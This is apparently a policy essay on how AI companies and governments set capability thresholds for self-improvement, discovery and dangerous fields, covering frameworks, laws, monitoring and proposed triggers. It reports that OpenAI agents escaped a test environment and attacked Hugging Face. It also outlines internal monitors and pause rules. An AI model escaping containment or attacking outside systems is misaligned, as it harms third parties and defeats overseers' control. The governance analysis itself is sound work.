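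The same critique found that in OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only tracked field without outside evaluators. Government institutes and private companies had tested the model's abilities in biology and hacking. METR's work at Anthropic shows that outsiders can also assess research acceleration, at least when a company gives them access to its data and staff.

According to FutureSearch, Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists the status of both critical capability levels (CCLs) as "CCL not reached". In September, OpenAI ruled out its own Critical level in general terms, writing that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement "is not happening today".

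OpenAI's High level is harder to judge. A system the company calls a research intern sounds less capable than a mid-career engineer, but the threshold concerns how much the system helps researchers. OpenAI's researchers already run agents for about three times as many hours as they work themselves.

Companies can also change their commitments as the threshold gets closer. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's 2025 revision let it consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. It had previously promised not to release anything above medium risk. Anthropic's 2026 revision dropped a promise to stop training if its safeguards weren't ready, because it thought a pause by one company might only leave less careful rivals in the lead. Both changes recognize that one company can't make the world safe by stopping alone. But they weaken voluntary commitments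 most under intense competition, when the danger may also be greatest.

### Where discovery comes into the frameworks

None of the three frameworks has a level for scientific discovery in general. OpenAI's comes closest to explaining why. It tracks a capability only if the risk meets five conditions:

- Someone can describe a plausible path from the capability to severe harm.
- Tests can measure abilities that closely track that harm.
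- The harm would be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- People couldn't have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021.
- The harm would be immediate, or nobody could prevent it once it had begun.

"The ability to make discoveries" does not meet the first two conditions, because it covers discoveries about anything from prime numbers to pathogens. The framework mentions that OpenAI was "on the cusp of systems that can do new science", but only as a reason for planning safeguards.

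Within particular fields, discovery often marks the difference between High and Critical. In biology, a model is High if it gives meaningful help to people with basic training who want to create known threats. It is Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole process of creating a regulated or new threat without human involvement. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems on its own.

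Anthropic's policy comes closest to a general threshold. Its list of fields that affect international security includes energy, robotics and weapons as well as AI, so a system that rapidly discovered better batteries might meet it. However, the policy is about the speed and scale of research, so a single discovery wouldn't be enough.

Field-by-field lists have one serious gap, because the first condition requires someone to have already imagined the harm. Few people had imagined the harm from nuclear fission before 1938. OpenAI partly allows for this with a second list of "Research Categories", including nuclear and radiological threats, where it is still working out the dangers or how to measure them, but this list also leaves out dangers no one has thought of.

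### What happened when companies applied limits

OpenAI's framework had its first serious test in July 2026, when a group of the company's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reported a dispute about whether this meant that OpenAI had already passed its Critical level for cybersecurity. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, argued that if it hadn't, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Another view was that the threshold might require a more severe kind of flaw, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of an operating system.

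The wording allowed both readings, because a Critical model must be able to exploit flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems", and one attack on one company isn't enough to tell whether a model can do that. The attack was still strong evidence that something had gone wrong, so OpenAI had reason to act before anyone settled the definition.

On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research systems, OpenAI shut down the service in which models ran code during training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Some other research resumed sooner, and the largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August.

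OpenAI also extended its monitoring. Detectors now check a model's internal activity as it produces each token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems. If staff can't rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes, they are supposed to pause the work. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it watches. That is a large continuing burden, though a small one compared with stopping research altogether.

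The second limit, from 7 August, confined work on the Astra model to more secure systems because of the model's suspected hacking abilities. Most of the processors this freed went to other models. The published percentages imply that Astra-class work had been using about a quarter of the processors in the analysed training runs, and that total use fell by only about 2%.

This isn't a failure if the purpose was to contain one dangerous model. But if a government wanted more time for safety research, restricting a single model would achieve little, because the company could use the same processors to improve its other models or develop methods for the next one. To slow progress overall, a rule would have to limit total computing power or govern how companies use the part they free up. OpenAI accepts that discussions about the pace of AI should cover where restricted computing power goes.

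On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI was to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. It began releasing Astra, with stronger safeguards, within days of the announcement. The framework didn't specify what those safeguards would be, so outsiders couldn't have checked in advance whether they would be sufficient. The May critique had raised the same objection about self-improvement. A commitment of this kind still forces a company to stop and think, but the company decides under commercial pressure what will let it resume.

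The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reported that Anthropic had blocked protein design and other sensitive biology tasks on Claude Fable 5 because the same skills could help someone build a biological weapon. The company was developing a vetted access programme for scientists.

The block limits who can use an ability and lets supervised research with it continue. Claude designed its proteins with publicly available programs, which a determined expert can still run without it. The block therefore matters most for people who lack that expertise, and it also takes the tool away from the small laboratories that most need the help. A good vetting programme would reduce this problem, but if approval takes months, researchers may turn to a less careful company's model.

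All these limits followed evidence of a specific danger. Neither an AI discovery nor a threshold for automated AI research triggered any of them, even though OpenAI announced its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations a week after it rated Astra Critical.

### Why more data may not settle the argument

A January 2026 report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, gives reasons to doubt that companies can rely on waiting until the evidence shows whether automated research will cause a rapid acceleration. The report, by Toner and colleagues, describes a closed workshop held in July 2025 for people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society.

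Participants with strong opinions mostly fell into two groups. One expected rapid progress to AI far more capable than people, and the other expected progress to level off with AI still short of people in some important areas. Each group could explain away evidence for the other's view. For example, models at the time struggled to use a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expected slow progress could attribute this to a basic limit on the models' intelligence, while someone who expected fast progress could blame poor software tools that developers would soon fix.

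Evidence of rapid progress could also be read two ways. If AI took over more research tasks each month, one side would see the start of a feedback loop. The other could reply that companies were automating the tasks that were easiest to describe and check, and would soon be left with the harder ones.

The workshop's four possible futures would also look alike at first, with AI automating more of the research. CSET describes a runaway acceleration, an acceleration that fizzles out, one held back by tasks that AI can't do, and one in which people keep finding new kinds of work to contribute. By the time it is clear which one is happening, it may be too late to prepare for a runaway acceleration.

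Later events have only partly supported this. METR's assessment of Anthropic led the AI Futures Project to bring its forecasts forward, so new data can change minds. But that group already took rapid acceleration seriously, and Erdil's median forecast for full automation is still 2040.

CSET nevertheless argues for better indicators. It ranks the skills of AI research, from lowest to highest, as engineering, running experiments, proposing ideas and setting strategy. In January it knew of no benchmarks for the top two. InnovationEval and the TASTE test of research proposals have since begun to measure how well models propose ideas, and results from both suggest that models are much weaker at this than at engineering.

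Other useful signs are inside the companies. CSET suggests tracking:

- how much computing power goes to experiments designed mainly by AI;
- how often people review or correct the work that they hand over;
- whether companies stop hiring junior engineers;
- how far the best internal model is ahead of the best public one.

The last of these could reveal that a company was keeping its strongest systems for its own research. Hiring might change too slowly to give much warning, since a company could keep staff on with little to do before laying anyone off. At present, outsiders learn most of this only when companies choose to publish it.

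Better indicators can help define when a rule should take effect, even if they don't settle whether it ever will. People who disagree about whether AI research will speed up fivefold can accept a rule that imposes strict controls only if it does, as long as they agree on how to measure the speed-up. Those who expect it want the controls ready in time, and those who think it will never happen expect the rule to be almost no burden.

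### What the law requires

Current laws rely mainly on disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act took effect in January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Developers must publish information about new models and report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers harm from weapons, from cyberattacks and serious crimes by AI, and from loss of control. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, has a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

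The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's figure. Its developer must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents. Companies can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Under the code, they define levels of risk and estimate when their models will pass the highest level reached so far, which is the closest thing in current law to a duty to forecast. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets the Californian and European requirements.

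A limit on the number of calculations used in training is useful as a trigger because a company knows before training starts whether its model will exceed it. But the number is a poor guide to what the model will be able to do, and as training methods improve, more capable models will stay below the same limit. Neither law has a threshold for scientific discovery.

These laws also depend heavily on companies' own frameworks. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* argues that the main weakness of current law is that nobody proactively checks whether companies keep the promises in their frameworks. It treats the lack of fixed technical standards as a smaller problem, since nobody yet knows which standards would be best. The two problems are connected, because vague frameworks limit what any audit could find. An auditor can check a promise to encrypt a model more easily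 than a promise to reduce risk "sufficiently".

### Proposals to track recursive self-improvement

OpenAI wants governments to require AI companies to report publicly on their progress towards recursive self-improvement. It made this request in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a proposal for federal law published in June 2026, and said there that it already saw "early signs" of AI accelerating its own development. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would treat recursive self-improvement as urgent and develop standards for independent assessments. The law would also override state laws on the same risks.

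That last part could leave the public with less protection if Congress adopted weak reporting rules and cancelled stronger state ones. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises the practical objection that the proposal's duties have to be met in sequence, but their prerequisites are unstated. For example, companies can't publish comparable reports until there is agreement on what they should measure.

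According to *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI asked the United States in September to lead an international effort on how to measure autonomous research inside companies, which automated processes should trigger immediate human review, and how to classify and report incidents. The standards would not be licences or require approval before release, and each government would decide whether to put them into law.

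This kind of tracking provides a measurement and perhaps a threshold level, but apart from the human review, it doesn't specify a response. Kahn reports that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, favours going further by making the three companies' frameworks mandatory, with outside auditors, government agencies and international bodies to enforce them. Pachocki also hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until shared standards exist.

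In November, Pachocki proposed limits for the whole industry, using perplexity as the shared measure, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If it gives the correct tokens in a passage of *N* tokens the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is:

exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*N*)

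A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity. Perplexity is easy to measure and changes smoothly, so regulators could set a series of perplexity thresholds and see when a company is approaching the next one. They would need everyone to use the same secret text and to adjust for models that divide words into tokens differently.

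Perplexity is a much weaker guide to what a finished system can do. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at mathematics or hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Running more agents can also increase what a system can do without changing its perplexity, and OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem. A perplexity limit would work better as an early warning than as the only limit.

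Another proposal avoids thresholds almost entirely. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* suggests requiring companies to produce structured safety documents before they continue any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. The long-term aim is a full safety case, an evidence-based argument of the kind used in the aviation and nuclear industries. Nobody would have to predict which ability will be dangerous, because the company would have to argue for safety every time. But someone would still have to decide what evidence is good enough, which would lead to the same disputes over levels.

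### Three designs for a trigger

A government that wants a trigger could base it on scientific discovery by AI, automated AI research or dangers in particular fields. The best response differs for each.

| Trigger | Evidence that sets it off | Suitable response | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for discovery | Specialists confirm a significant AI discovery | A review of whether existing safety tests are out of date | It doesn't identify the danger |
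| One for AI research automation | AI speeds up AI research by a set amount, or can continue it without people | Tighter security, outside oversight and limits on internal use | Companies hold most of the evidence |
| Separate ones by field | A model passes tests for a specific ability, such as designing pathogens | Vetted access, screening and preparation by the people at risk | It misses fields that nobody is watching |

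The events of 2026 are a rough test of the first design. If a government had decided to act on the first AI discovery to settle a famous question, the unit distance result in May could have qualified, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. But officials would not have learned from a result about points in a plane that they needed to improve the security of test environments. Confirmation might also have come too late. If the rule had allowed six months for someone to find an earlier publication, it could not have taken effect until November.

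A discovery trigger could still be useful if the response were modest. After an important AI result, a company could spend a few weeks checking whether the model had abilities that its safety tests didn't cover. This would help fill the gap in the lists of dangerous fields, and a false alarm would do little harm.

A trigger based on automated AI research suits stronger action, because acceleration leaves less time to deal with every other danger. It also needs a rule for uncertain measurements. Suppose a law applied when progress reached twice its earlier rate. METR's range for Anthropic is about 1.3 to 3 times, so the best estimate would meet the condition but the low end wouldn't. A cautious law might require better security and outside inspection once the high end passed two, and halt development only once the low end did. Companies would then have a reason to share more data, since a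 narrower range could spare them unnecessary restrictions.

Triggers set separately for each field have the best record so far, though that record is short. OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold changed how the company handled Astra before release, and the danger it described was specific enough to suggest what to do. Field-specific triggers can also help people prepare for benefits, such as a large supply of drug candidates.

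Field triggers would work best alongside a trigger for AI research. Each field's limit depends on an assumption about how quickly models improve, so if measurements show that improvement has sped up, all the limits should move automatically.
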